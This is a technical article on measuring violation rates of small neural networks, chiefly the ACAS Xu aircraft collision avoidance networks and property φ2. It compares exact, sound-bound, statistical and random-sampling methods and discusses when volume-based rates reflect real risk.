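# Violation rates for neural networks with few inputs: aircraft collision avoidance, small controllers and tabular models

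## The networks and the properties they are checked against

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove statements about trained neural networks. A typical statement is that a network never outputs a certain command while its sensor readings stay within certain limits. Most verification tools report only whether the statement holds for every input in that region. Some instead report the violation rate, which is the share of the region where the statement fails. A low rate does not prove that the network is safe. Researchers compute violation rates mainly for networks with few inputs, from five to a few tens. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that tell an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

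### What a verifier decides

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Training sets the weights, and after that the network is a deterministic function. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example with two inputs and one output. For the input (1, 0), the first weighted sums are 5 and −1, ReLU changes them to 5 and 0, and the last weighted sum is −5.

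A property is a rule of the form "for every input in this region, the network's output must satisfy this condition". The inputs the rule covers form the property region, which is usually a box with one interval per input. In the example by Marzari and colleagues, the property region is the unit square, where both inputs run from 0 to 1, and the output must be at least 0. The input (1, 0) lies in the square and gives −5, so it is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property.

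In its standard form, verification is the problem of deciding whether a counterexample to a property exists. The tool searches for an input that satisfies the negation of the property, so it returns SAT ("satisfiable") if there is a counterexample and UNSAT if the property holds at every point of the region. In practice, the tool can also run out of time.

Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or blocks it. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network becomes a linear function that a standard solver can handle quickly. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, so timeouts are unsurprising. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the decision problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their solver, also called Reluplex, lets neurons' values temporarily break the max(0, x) relation and repairs them one at a time. It splits the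 problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each, the depth of nested splits stayed far below 300. The solver used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues report that they kept rounding errors small but could not guarantee that an UNSAT result is a strict proof.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems meant to succeed TCAS II, the system that large airliners carry today. The variant for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, avoids collisions by turning. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. At each step ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC, meaning carry on), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

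The collision avoidance logic began as a lookup table. Its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and undesirable outcomes carry a cost. Before any flight, dynamic programming computes the expected cost of every advisory in every state. In the air, the system finds the table's grid point nearest to the current state and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Seven variables describe the state: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory, included to keep the advice consistent from one step to the next.

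The table that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* has 120 million grid points with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers take up about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, even after an earlier thinning had shrunk the table by a factor of 180. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a bigger version, with five tables of nearly 90 million states each. Older certified avionics cannot hold tables this large, and Julian and colleagues put the practical limit at about 120 megabytes. They therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, penalizing most heavily the errors that could change which advisory ranks first.

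The networks that verification researchers use are a later refinement. To make each lookup faster, the developers fixed two of the seven variables, τ and the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for every combination of their values. Nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and five previous advisories give 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The network N₂,₃, for example, is used when the previous advisory was weak left and τ is 5 seconds. Each network takes the five remaining variables as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs one score for each of the five advisories. The networks match the tables imperfectly, and Boniol and colleagues found the match much worse where the table calls for a turn than where it does not.

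The table below gives the five inputs. The input range covers all the values for which the developers built the networks. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, took it from the constants that scale the inputs for training, and Katz and colleagues use the same limits. The last column is for property φ2, discussed later.

| Input | Meaning | Unit | Input range | Property region of φ2 |
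|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

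The greatest distance is about ten nautical miles. Beyond it the advice is always clear of conflict.

Each of the five outputs is a score for one advisory, and the aircraft receives the advisory with the lowest score. Julian and colleagues use the opposite sign, so in their paper the highest score determines the advisory. Katz and colleagues and Sheikhi and Bak both state that the released networks use the minimum. Applying the older convention to these networks reverses the meaning of most ACAS Xu properties.

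The networks output scores for all five advisories, though the aircraft needs only one, because ACAS Xu combines scores before choosing. Sensors are imprecise, so it considers several possible true states, weights the scores at each by that state's likelihood, and picks the advisory with the best total. It can also combine the scores for several intruders. An advisory that ranks second or fifth at one state can therefore still affect what the aircraft does, so properties about the lower end of the ranking are somewhat relevant.

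### Property φ2

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, φ1 to φ10, for these networks. The second, φ2, is often used to measure violations because so many of the networks violate it. The appendix to their paper defines it for inputs with ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, and leaves the two angles free. The property requires that clear of conflict (COC) not have the maximal score. Katz and colleagues tested φ2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory is not COC.

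Property φ2 requires that clear of conflict (COC) never be ranked worst when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. This is a weak requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network scores COC at 20, weak left at 15, weak right at 18, strong left at 25 and strong right at 30. The network advises weak left, which has the lowest score, so the aircraft turns for an intruder some nine nautical miles away. Yet φ2 is satisfied, because two advisories score worse than COC. The property fails only if COC scores above all four turns. A violation is thus a needless turn (or a strong preference for one). The property does not cover missed turns, though someone who hears that a collision avoidance network "violates a safety property" on some share of its inputs will probably picture one.

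The region for φ2 covers the top 8 percent of the distances, the top 5 percent of the ownship's speeds and the bottom 5 percent of the intruder's, or about one part in 5,000 of the whole input box. The speeds are extreme, since 1,145 feet per second is faster than sound at sea level and 60 feet per second is about 36 knots. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, chose realistic speeds for simulated encounters, using 100 to 1,145 feet per second for the ownship and 60 to 1,145 for the intruder. The thresholds of φ2 are exactly at the outer ends of those ranges, so its region touches the realistic one only along an edge. The intruder is "distant", but the angles are free, so it can be dead ahead, and at these speeds the ownship would then reach it in under a minute.

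Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks and proved the property for the remaining one. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can produce a turn even for a far-away intruder if the aircraft was already turning. A bias towards repeating "weak left" explains why weak left scores better than COC, but φ2 fails only when COC also scores worse than weak right and strong right, which the bias does not explain.

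Published figures for φ2 may not all refer to the same condition. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) states the property the other way round, requiring that COC not be the best action, so an input is unsafe when COC has the lowest score. Since φ2 concerns a distant, slow intruder, this would make the sensible advice a violation. The same output condition appears in φ3 and φ4, which concern an intruder directly ahead and less than 1,800 feet away. If the experiments followed the printed wording, their probabilities are for a different event from the one Katz and colleagues defined and cannot be compared with figures for the original φ2.

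Units are a second source of confusion. The networks take scaled inputs, so the thresholds in the files that verifiers read are also scaled, not given in feet and feet per second. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for writing a property once and passing it to several verifiers, describes this as a gap between what experts specify and what the software checks. The gap can affect results. In tests for that paper, the Python interface to the verifier Marabou produced a counterexample to the scaled version of φ10, although Marabou itself proves the property.

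### The 2026 competition, and two other families of networks

ACAS Xu is still a standard test nearly a decade after Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists it in the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property. Properties φ1 to φ4 are checked on all 45 networks, and φ5 to φ10 on one network each. With a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. In 2017, Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove φ1 for 41 networks, and it did not finish φ7, which covers the whole input range.

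For these networks, the question of whether a violation exists is settled, at least for the ten original properties. Answering it is still not trivial, as a deliberately minimal baseline tool solved only 92 instances. The organisers also had to tighten their rules on near misses. They now rerun every submitted counterexample on a fixed reference installation. A counterexample that breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer counts as proof that another tool's UNSAT result was wrong.

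The same competition has a benchmark for small controllers, cersyve, built on control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks are safety certificates, functions that define a set of safe states that the controlled system should never leave. The property region is the entire bounded state space, whereas φ2 covers only a small part of its input space. Six of the twelve instances hold and six have counterexamples.

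Studies of violation rates also cover other small controllers. In the cart-pole task, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, typically using four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. Navigation networks for wheeled robots take the position of the goal and a set of lidar distances, one for each direction of a laser scanner. A typical property forbids the robot to drive forward when the front distances fall below some threshold. A network for a robot arm usually takes the joint angles and the gripper's target position.

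The third family is classifiers on tabular records. Each input is a column of the table, such as age, income or number of earlier loans, and the output is a class, for example whether to grant credit. The properties often concern fairness or consistency, such as requiring that two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute receive the same decision.

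## What a violation rate is and how it is computed

A verifier that returns a counterexample to φ2 has found one input on which the network violates the property. The answer is SAT whether the network fails on a tiny part of the property region around that input or on half of the region. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli proposed measuring the share of the region on which the network fails in their 2021 paper *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and called it the violation rate. They wanted to compare robot controllers, whose properties cover such wide regions that few networks satisfy them everywhere.

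Let R be the property region and V the violating set, the part of R where the network breaks the property. The violation rate is |V| / |R|, where the bars denote the number of points if the inputs lie on a grid, or the volume if they vary continuously. The rate is also the probability that an input drawn uniformly at random from R breaks the property.

A counterexample almost always implies a rate above zero. These networks are continuous functions, so if an input breaks a property by a clear margin, nearby inputs break it too, and together they fill some volume. A counterexample where two scores tie exactly can be an exception. The volume can be tiny, and a SAT result does not show how large it is.

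### Counting points and measuring volume

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the definition with their two-input network, whose output must not be negative anywhere on the unit square. Rounding each input to two decimals gives 101 values per input and 101² = 10,201 input pairs. The output is negative on 8,951 of them, so the violation rate is 8,951 / 10,201, or 87.7 percent. Ten random inputs from the square would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least eight violations.

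At three decimals the same square has 1,001² = 1,002,001 points, and roughly 879,000 of them would be violations. The count grows a hundredfold, but the share barely changes because only points close to the border between the safe and the violating part can shift it. That border runs through a couple of hundred of the 10,000 grid cells at two decimals and a couple of thousand of the million cells at three.

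A raw count therefore means little without the size of its grid, and the same paper gets one wrong. For the ACAS Xu network N₂,₇ and property φ2, Marzari and colleagues compute a lower limit of 2.35 percent on the violation rate. They add that this amounts to at least 23,547 violating points at three decimals, where an ordinary verifier returns just one. But 23,547 is 2.35 percent of 1,001², the size of a grid over two inputs, and the network has five. A five-input grid with 1,001 values per input has about 10¹⁵ points, and 2.35 percent of that is about 24 trillion. The percentage is still usable, but the count is too low by a factor of about a billion.

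The share is stable only if the grid is fine compared with the region. For φ2, Marzari and colleagues tried grids of one, three and five decimals and obtained intervals for the rate that were on average 64.8, 2.83 and 2.2 percentage points wide. In the scaled units that the networks take, the distance interval of φ2 is about 0.08 wide and the two speed intervals are 0.05 wide. A grid with steps of 0.1 has at most one point on each of these three axes, which probably explains why the one-decimal intervals were so wide.

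### Cutting the region into boxes

Most of the algorithms are based on the same procedure. Its exact version runs an ordinary verifier up to twice on each box, starting with the whole property region.

1. Run the verifier on the property. If the result is UNSAT, the box contains no violation and adds nothing to the total.
2. Otherwise, run the verifier on the opposite property, which means searching for a safe input. If the result is UNSAT, every input in the box is a violation, and the whole volume of the box goes into the total.
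3. Otherwise the box is mixed. Cut it into two equal halves and apply the same steps to each.

When no mixed box is left, the total divided by the volume of the region is the violation rate.

Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and violates the property when the input is below 0.3. Cutting the interval at 0.5 leaves a safe right half. Cutting the left half at 0.25 gives a violating box from 0 to 0.25 and a mixed box from 0.25 to 0.5. Cuts at 0.375 and 0.3125 remove safe pieces from the mixed box, and a cut at 0.28125 adds another violating box. The violating boxes add up to 0.28125 and the remaining mixed box has width 0.03125, so the violation rate lies between 0.28125 and 0.3125. Because halving never lands exactly on 0.3, the procedure continues until someone stops it, unless the inputs lie on a grid, where a box eventually shrinks to a single point.

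The number of mixed boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Mixed boxes are the ones that the border of the violating set passes through, and this border has one dimension fewer than the region. If each box is a hundredth as wide as the region, a border that runs right across the region passes through about 100 boxes with two inputs, 100 million with five and 10¹⁸ with ten.

Marzari and colleagues tested the exact counter on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. With two inputs, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. It had no result after 24 hours with five or ten inputs, or for φ2 on the ACAS Xu networks.

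### Why exact counting is hard

A problem in NP asks whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P") asks how many solutions there are. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violating inputs is #P-complete by reusing the construction Katz and colleagues used to prove ordinary verification NP-complete.

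The construction turns a logical formula into a ReLU network. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and every clause must be true. Each variable becomes an input with the value 0 or 1, and the network computes "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output is the sum of these values, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when the whole formula is true. Now call that output a violation. Every way of making the formula true is then one violating input, and every violating input is one way of making the formula true. For the one-clause formula "a or b or c", seven of the eight inputs are violations. A fast method for counting violating inputs would also count the solutions of any such formula, which Leslie Valiant showed in 1979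 to be a #P-complete problem.

Approximating the count can also be hard. A method guaranteed to get within a factor of two of the true count would have to return zero whenever the count is zero, so it would also solve the NP-complete problem. Estimating the rate to within a fixed error, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is much easier, and random sampling does it with little computation. The theorem also concerns the worst case as problems grow, and Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, point out that it does not settle which problems can be solved in practice.

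### What the tools report

Each tool needs some way to stop cutting boxes, and what its figure means depends on how it treats the boxes that are still undecided.

ProVe, the 2021 tool of Corsi and colleagues, uses interval arithmetic instead of a complete verifier. Interval arithmetic carries a range of values through the network rather than a single value, and the output ranges it gives contain every possible output but are too wide. In one of their examples, a small network has inputs between 0 and 2 and between 1 and 5, and interval arithmetic limits the output to between 6 and 56. Halving the first input's range and combining the two results narrows this to between 8 and 54. ProVe keeps cutting the inputs into smaller boxes, many in parallel on a graphics processor, until each box's output range settles whether the property holds there or the box reaches a minimum size ε. Corsi and colleagues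 describe the resulting rate as an overestimate and treat a rate of 0 as a proof that the property holds. These claims are consistent only if the tool counts undecided boxes as violating.

The inflation depends on ε, so a rate from a tool that counts every touched box should be reported with the ε used. Suppose the violating set is a five-dimensional cube with a true rate of 1.43 percent, so that each side is about 0.43 of the region's. With boxes a tenth of the region wide, the cube touches five or six boxes along each axis, and the tool would report between 3.1 and 7.8 percent. With boxes a hundredth wide, it would report between 1.47 and 1.65 percent.

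ProVe_SLR, a successor from the same group, combines tighter output bounds with parallel splitting and runs until it has an exact rate. That rate can only be exact to some very fine resolution, because splitting the input space into boxes never finishes along a slanted border between safe and violating inputs.

Boetius and colleagues use the undecided boxes as an error margin. In each round, their algorithm takes the largest boxes and bounds the network's output on each with CROWN, a method that encloses the network between two linear functions. It then cuts the boxes that these bounds don't show to be wholly safe or wholly violating. The volume of the violating boxes is a lower limit on the rate, and one minus the volume of the safe boxes is an upper limit. The true rate always lies between these limits, which never loosen, so a user can stop when the gap is small enough. The algorithm also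 accepts input distributions other than the uniform one. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge on the true rate if the rule for choosing cuts eventually selects every input. The rule in their experiments does not meet that condition, which could slow convergence but cannot make a limit wrong. They also ignore rounding errors, which leaves a small doubt about the soundness of their bounds, as it does for an UNSAT result from Reluplex.

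CountingProVe, from the paper that defined the counting problem, is faster than exact counting but gives only an estimate. It samples violating inputs, cuts the region at their median along one axis, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, any given violating input is still in the box with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the violating volume in the box by 2ˢ gives an estimate that is correct on average.

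A single run can still greatly overestimate the rate, so the algorithm shrinks each estimate by a factor of 2^β. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, a shrunken estimate is above the true rate with a probability below 2^(−β). The smallest of t independent estimates is too high with a probability below 2^(−βt). Marzari and colleagues chose β = 0.02 and t = 350, which makes this probability about 0.8 percent. Running the algorithm on the safe inputs gives an upper limit in the same way. They report 99 percent confidence in the pair of limits, but if each can fail 0.8 percent of the time, the guarantee for both is only about 98.4 percent.

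The many runs are necessary for a narrow interval. On a two-input network with a true rate of 55.22 percent, these settings gave an interval from 54.13 to 57.5 percent in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and five runs, the algorithm finished in 32 seconds but gave an interval from 19 to 84 percent.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, sample inside each box instead. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, draws 3,500 random inputs from a box. If all are safe, it labels the box safe. If all are violations, it labels the box violating. Otherwise it splits the box, up to a fixed depth. The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If n random inputs from a box are all safe, then at least a share r of the box is safe, with confidence 1 − rⁿ. For r = 0.995 and n = 3,500, the chance of error is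 about two in a hundred million per box, so the total confidence stays above 99.9 percent even with 10,000 boxes.

One minus the volume of the safe boxes then serves as an upper limit on the violation rate, but the published limits don't include violations inside the "safe" boxes, which may make up as much as 0.5 percent of each box. The limit of 0.73 percent that Boetius and colleagues obtained for the network N₄,₉ therefore strictly guarantees only that the rate is at most about 1.2 percent. The actual share of violations in the safe boxes is probably much smaller than 0.5 percent. When Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on 252 safe boxes from a two-input network, only two contained any violations, and in both the share was below 0.05 percent.

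The group's newest variant, RF-ProVe, uses decision trees to find its boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, label 20,000 random inputs with the network's own answers and train many shallow trees on them. Each leaf of a tree is a box. The algorithm keeps the leaves that contain only the wanted kind of input. If a leaf has too few samples, the algorithm tests it with fresh ones and drops it if a single sample fails. With 99.9 percent confidence, at most 0.5 percent of a box that passes is wrong. The reported total works out at about 1,400 samples per box, the number for testing one box alone, so the 99.9 percent seems to apply to each box separately and not to the whole collection.

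On DubinsRejoin, an aircraft control task, RF-ProVe covered 90 percent of the target set with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. ε-ProVe reached 85 percent with 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems. On VCAS, a collision avoidance system, RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds and an exact method took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe covers a chosen share of the violating set but does not measure the violation rate. To check how much it has covered, it estimates the set's total volume by plain random sampling.

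### Violation rates for φ2

The table compares the methods on three ACAS Xu networks. Boetius and colleagues report the exact rates, their own limits and the ε-ProVe results. The CountingProVe intervals come from the paper that introduced that method, and the sampling estimates come from the paper on ε-ProVe.

| Network | ProVe_SLR, exact | Sound limits, 10 seconds | Sound limits, 1 minute | Sound limits, 1 hour | CountingProVe interval, about 4 hours | ε-ProVe upper limit | 1 million random inputs, about 0.5 seconds |
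|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.30–3.61% | 3.61% (65 s) | 1.44% |
| N₄,₉ | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.10–2.61% | 0.73% (20 s) | 0.15% |
| N₅,₈ | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 1.96–4.65% | 4.52% (57 s) | 2.26% |

The exact rate lies within every interval and below every upper limit. The times are not strictly comparable because Boetius and colleagues ran their algorithm and ε-ProVe on a ten-year-old four-core processor, while ProVe_SLR's developers timed it on a much newer machine with a graphics card.

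For N₄,₃ and N₅,₈, the sound upper limit after ten seconds is already lower than the one from ε-ProVe, which takes about a minute and is only statistically guaranteed. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are favourable cases. Their algorithm gave a tighter upper limit than ε-ProVe in less time on 13 of the 36 networks to which they apply φ2. The ε-ProVe limits also vary between tests. For N₄,₃, Boetius and colleagues report a second figure of 2.43 percent in 41 seconds, while the tool's developers obtained 2.62 percent.

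The gap between the sound limits shrinks slowly. For N₄,₃ it fell from 2.75 to 0.63 percentage points, a factor of 4.4, when the running time rose 360-fold. This is about the reduction expected from the geometry of the border. With five inputs, there are about 1/h⁴ mixed boxes of width h, and their total volume is proportional to h. The gap after processing N boxes is therefore proportional to 1/N^(1/4), and the fourth root of 360 is about 4.4. The rule is rough, since the gap shrank by a factor of 5.4 for N₅,₈ and 16 for N₄,₉.

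The rates are low across the whole family. Marzari and colleagues' sampling estimates for 32 networks that violate φ2 range from 0.15 percent for N₄,₉ to 2.8 percent for N₅,₇.

### Plain random sampling

The last column of the table took the least effort to compute. It estimates the violation rate by running the network on n points drawn uniformly at random from the property region and dividing the number of violations by n. For a true rate p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 1.43 percent and n = 100,000, the expected number of violations is about 1,430 and the standard error is 0.04 percentage points. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs to the network, so the estimate is as good for a network with fifty inputs as for one with five. The error also shrinks with the square root of the work, while the gap between the sound limits for a five-input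 network shrinks with roughly the fourth root.

With a million samples, the standard error for N₄,₃ is 0.012 percentage points, and the upper limit at 99.9 percent confidence is about 1.48 percent, computed in half a second. At the same nominal confidence, ε-ProVe needed 65 seconds for a limit of 3.61 percent. CountingProVe uses samples to choose its cuts, and Marzari and colleagues set the number at 3 million per cut for ACAS Xu. One such batch, drawn uniformly from the whole region, would give the rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, whereas the full algorithm takes four hours to return an interval two or three percentage points wide.

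For a two-input network, a grid at three decimals has about a million points. Trying every point should take around a second, but the exact counter took more than three hours. With five inputs, the same brute force would need about sixteen years, so cleverer methods start to be useful.

For one entry in the table, N₅,₈, the sampling estimate of 2.26 percent and the exact rate of 2.20 percent differ by four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The two computations may have used slightly different regions or rounding, but the gap is too small to matter for most purposes.

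Anyone who wants only the violation rate of a network this small has little reason to use anything but sampling. Formal methods offer certainty, among other things, but its practical value over sampling is modest because it is easy to raise the confidence of a sampled estimate. Going from 99.9 percent confidence to a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong only about doubles the margin on the estimate for N₄,₃.

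A proof that the rate is zero is stronger evidence than sampling without finding a violation. If a million samples contain no violation, the rate is below 0.0007 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, but nine times out of ten a million samples would miss a violating set that fills one ten-millionth of the region. For the network N₃,₃, ε-ProVe gave an upper limit of 0.00 percent in one second, the sound limits after a minute were 0 and 0.84 percent, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that no violation exists. ε-ProVe also gave 0.00 percent for N₃,₂, N₄,₂ and N₅,₃. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples to φ2 in all but one of the 36 networks, while Marzari and colleagues later proved that φ2 holds for two, N₃,₃ and N₄,₂. These two results cannot both be right, but under either one, at least two of the four networks violate φ2 on a set too small for ε-ProVe to detect.

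Splitting algorithms other than CountingProVe can also show where the violations are by listing boxes of inputs. Sampling yields only scattered points, and CountingProVe yields only an interval. For N₄,₃, ε-ProVe returned 2,395 safe boxes. An engineer can use such lists to override the network on inputs outside the safe boxes, or to collect new training examples from violating boxes. A long list of tiny boxes is hard to read and act on, so RF-ProVe is designed to return as few boxes as possible.

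## Why volume can mean something when the inputs are few

A violation rate gives equal weight to equal volumes of the property region. This weighting is hard to defend for a network that takes photographs as input, because almost every combination of pixel values is noise that no camera would record. The case for it is reasonable when a network has five physical inputs, and rests on five premises.

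1. Each input is a physical quantity with a unit, and designers chose its limits.
2. The property region is a set of situations that someone declared to matter, as opposed to a small neighbourhood of one recorded input.
3. Most points in the region are states that could occur.
4. An engineer can divide each axis as finely as the sensor measures it, and can therefore list, draw and inspect the violating set.
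5. If real inputs spread somewhat unevenly over the region, the violation rate misjudges the risk only somewhat.

ACAS Xu satisfies these premises better than most networks do, although the last one is doubtful even there.

### Quantities with units

One percent of the ACAS Xu distance axis is 608 feet, and an engineer can judge how much that separation matters, which is much harder to do for one percent of a pixel's brightness scale. The limits of the axes are also deliberate. Beyond 60,760 feet the system always advises "clear of conflict", and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) treats the training ranges of all five inputs as the conditions under which the system has to prevent collisions.

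But limits of this kind only define the range where the network has to work. They don't show which distances within that range matter more, and the developers evidently thought that some do. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, built a similar lookup table from the developers' open-source code. Its 32 distance values are unevenly spaced, with five between 2,000 and 7,000 feet, where even spacing would put two or three.

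The input limits can also determine whether a system is found safe. Bak and Tran found collisions within the full ranges, but after narrowing the ownship's speed range they could prove that a version of the system using rounded states was safe. A designer who sets a generous limit as a precaution therefore changes what any share of the volume means.

### Declared situations

Katz and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the ACAS Xu networks. Besides checking φ1 to φ10, they picked five arbitrary inputs and asked whether the best advisory stays the same throughout a cube around each, extending a distance δ to either side in scaled units. For one of the five, the largest safe δ lay between 0.025 and 0.05. A violation rate inside such a cube would only describe random changes to one arbitrary input. The region of φ2 describes a kind of encounter, with a distant, slow intruder at any bearing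 and on any heading.

Size has little to do with the difference. A cube with δ = 0.1 that lies wholly inside the input range fills 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent, of it, which is more than the 0.020 percent or so that the region of φ2 fills. The cube, however, holds each of the five quantities near one value, while φ2 leaves both angles free.

The drawback of that freedom is that very different patterns of violations can produce the same rate, because the rate is an average over everything the declaration covers. The violation rate of N₄,₃ for φ2 is 1.43 percent. That figure could come from thin streaks of violations across all bearings, or from a single sector of bearings about 5 degrees wide in which the network fails at every distance, heading and speed. An intruder in that sector would trigger the fault every time, and a programmer would probably find and fix it quickly.

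### States that could occur

Two aircraft can be at any distance and bearing from each other, on any headings and at any speeds. No formula ties one of the five ACAS Xu inputs to the other four, so a random point in the input range nearly always describes a possible encounter. Power grids are more constrained. In the grids that Büttner, Kurths and Hellmann (2022) study in *Ambient Forcing*, voltages and currents must obey Kirchhoff's circuit laws, and loads draw a fixed amount of power. The valid states form a curved surface inside the box of all values, and a surface has no volume, so a random point from the box is valid with probability zero. They obtain valid random states by starting from normal operation and pushing the system in a random direction, keeping at every instant only the part of the push that the constraints allow. Lidar scans and tabular records have a milder form of this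 problem, since many combinations of their values describe no possible room or person.

A possible state can still be very rare. The speeds in φ2 are extreme, and the system uses the networks that violate φ2 only after it has advised a turn. In the model of Bak and Tran, every encounter begins beyond 60,760 feet with clear of conflict as the previous advisory. The region of φ2 is the outermost 4,812 feet of the range. An ownship that flies straight at the intruder at 1,145 feet per second or more crosses this region in about four seconds, and the system decides once per second. The system uses a network such as N₄,₃ there on the way in only if it advises a turn for a distant, slow intruder within those few seconds, which it mostly should not do. The ownship can also pass through the region on the way out, after a real avoidance manoeuvre. How often these inputs occur therefore depends on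 the networks' earlier advice as well as on the air traffic, and the violation rate takes neither into account.

### Listing the violating set

When a network has only a few input variables, an engineer can round their values to a grid and test every combination. Jia and Rinard put a rounding step in front of the network that moves every sensor reading to the nearest point of the lookup table's grid. The grid then contains every input the network can receive, so running the network on all of its points decides any property exactly and avoids the rounding errors a verifier can make. Their grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points, and running the larger of their two networks on all of them took 0.87 seconds. The region of property φ9 contains only 60 of these points, so a single violation there would give a violation rate of 1.7 percent.

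That grid is much coarser than any sensor, with angles in steps of 9 degrees and speeds in steps of 50 feet per second. Suppose the instruments resolve 10 feet, 1 degree and 10 feet per second, which are invented but plausible figures. The region of φ2 then has about 2 billion points and the whole input range about 10 trillion. At the speed of the smaller network in the same tests, evaluating every point would take roughly a quarter of an hour for φ2 and just under two months for the whole range. So the premise holds comfortably for φ2 and, with several machines, for the whole range.

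A list of violating inputs is also useful without any assumption about probabilities. Corsi and colleagues set the step size of their search for violations to the precision of the lidar for a wheeled robot, and to the 2 degrees that a joint moves in one step for a robot arm. They proposed storing the violating boxes and comparing each new input with the list before the arm moves. The arm takes about 0.01 seconds per step. Checking the list took less time than that at the low violation rates of their best networks, but at a rate of about 12 percent it took about a second, which is too slow. A low rate is useful here because it keeps the list short enough to check before each step.

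Inspecting the list is harder than producing it. Nobody can look at a five-dimensional set directly, so people draw slices. Katz and colleagues show a slice viewed from above, with the heading and both speeds fixed, in which colour marks the best advisory for each position of the intruder. They warn that such a picture is based on a finite number of samples and may miss wrong advisories between them. A violating set that is thin in the drawn directions and long in the others would be easy to miss. Still, with only five inputs, a patient engineer can go through hundreds of slices, which seems a fair reading of "inspect".

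### When real inputs are not uniform

The operational distribution is the distribution of the inputs that the network receives in use. The density ratio is how many times more likely an input is under this distribution than under the uniform distribution. If the density ratio never exceeds c, the operational failure probability is at most c times the violation rate. With several inputs, c can be so large that this bound gives little reassurance.

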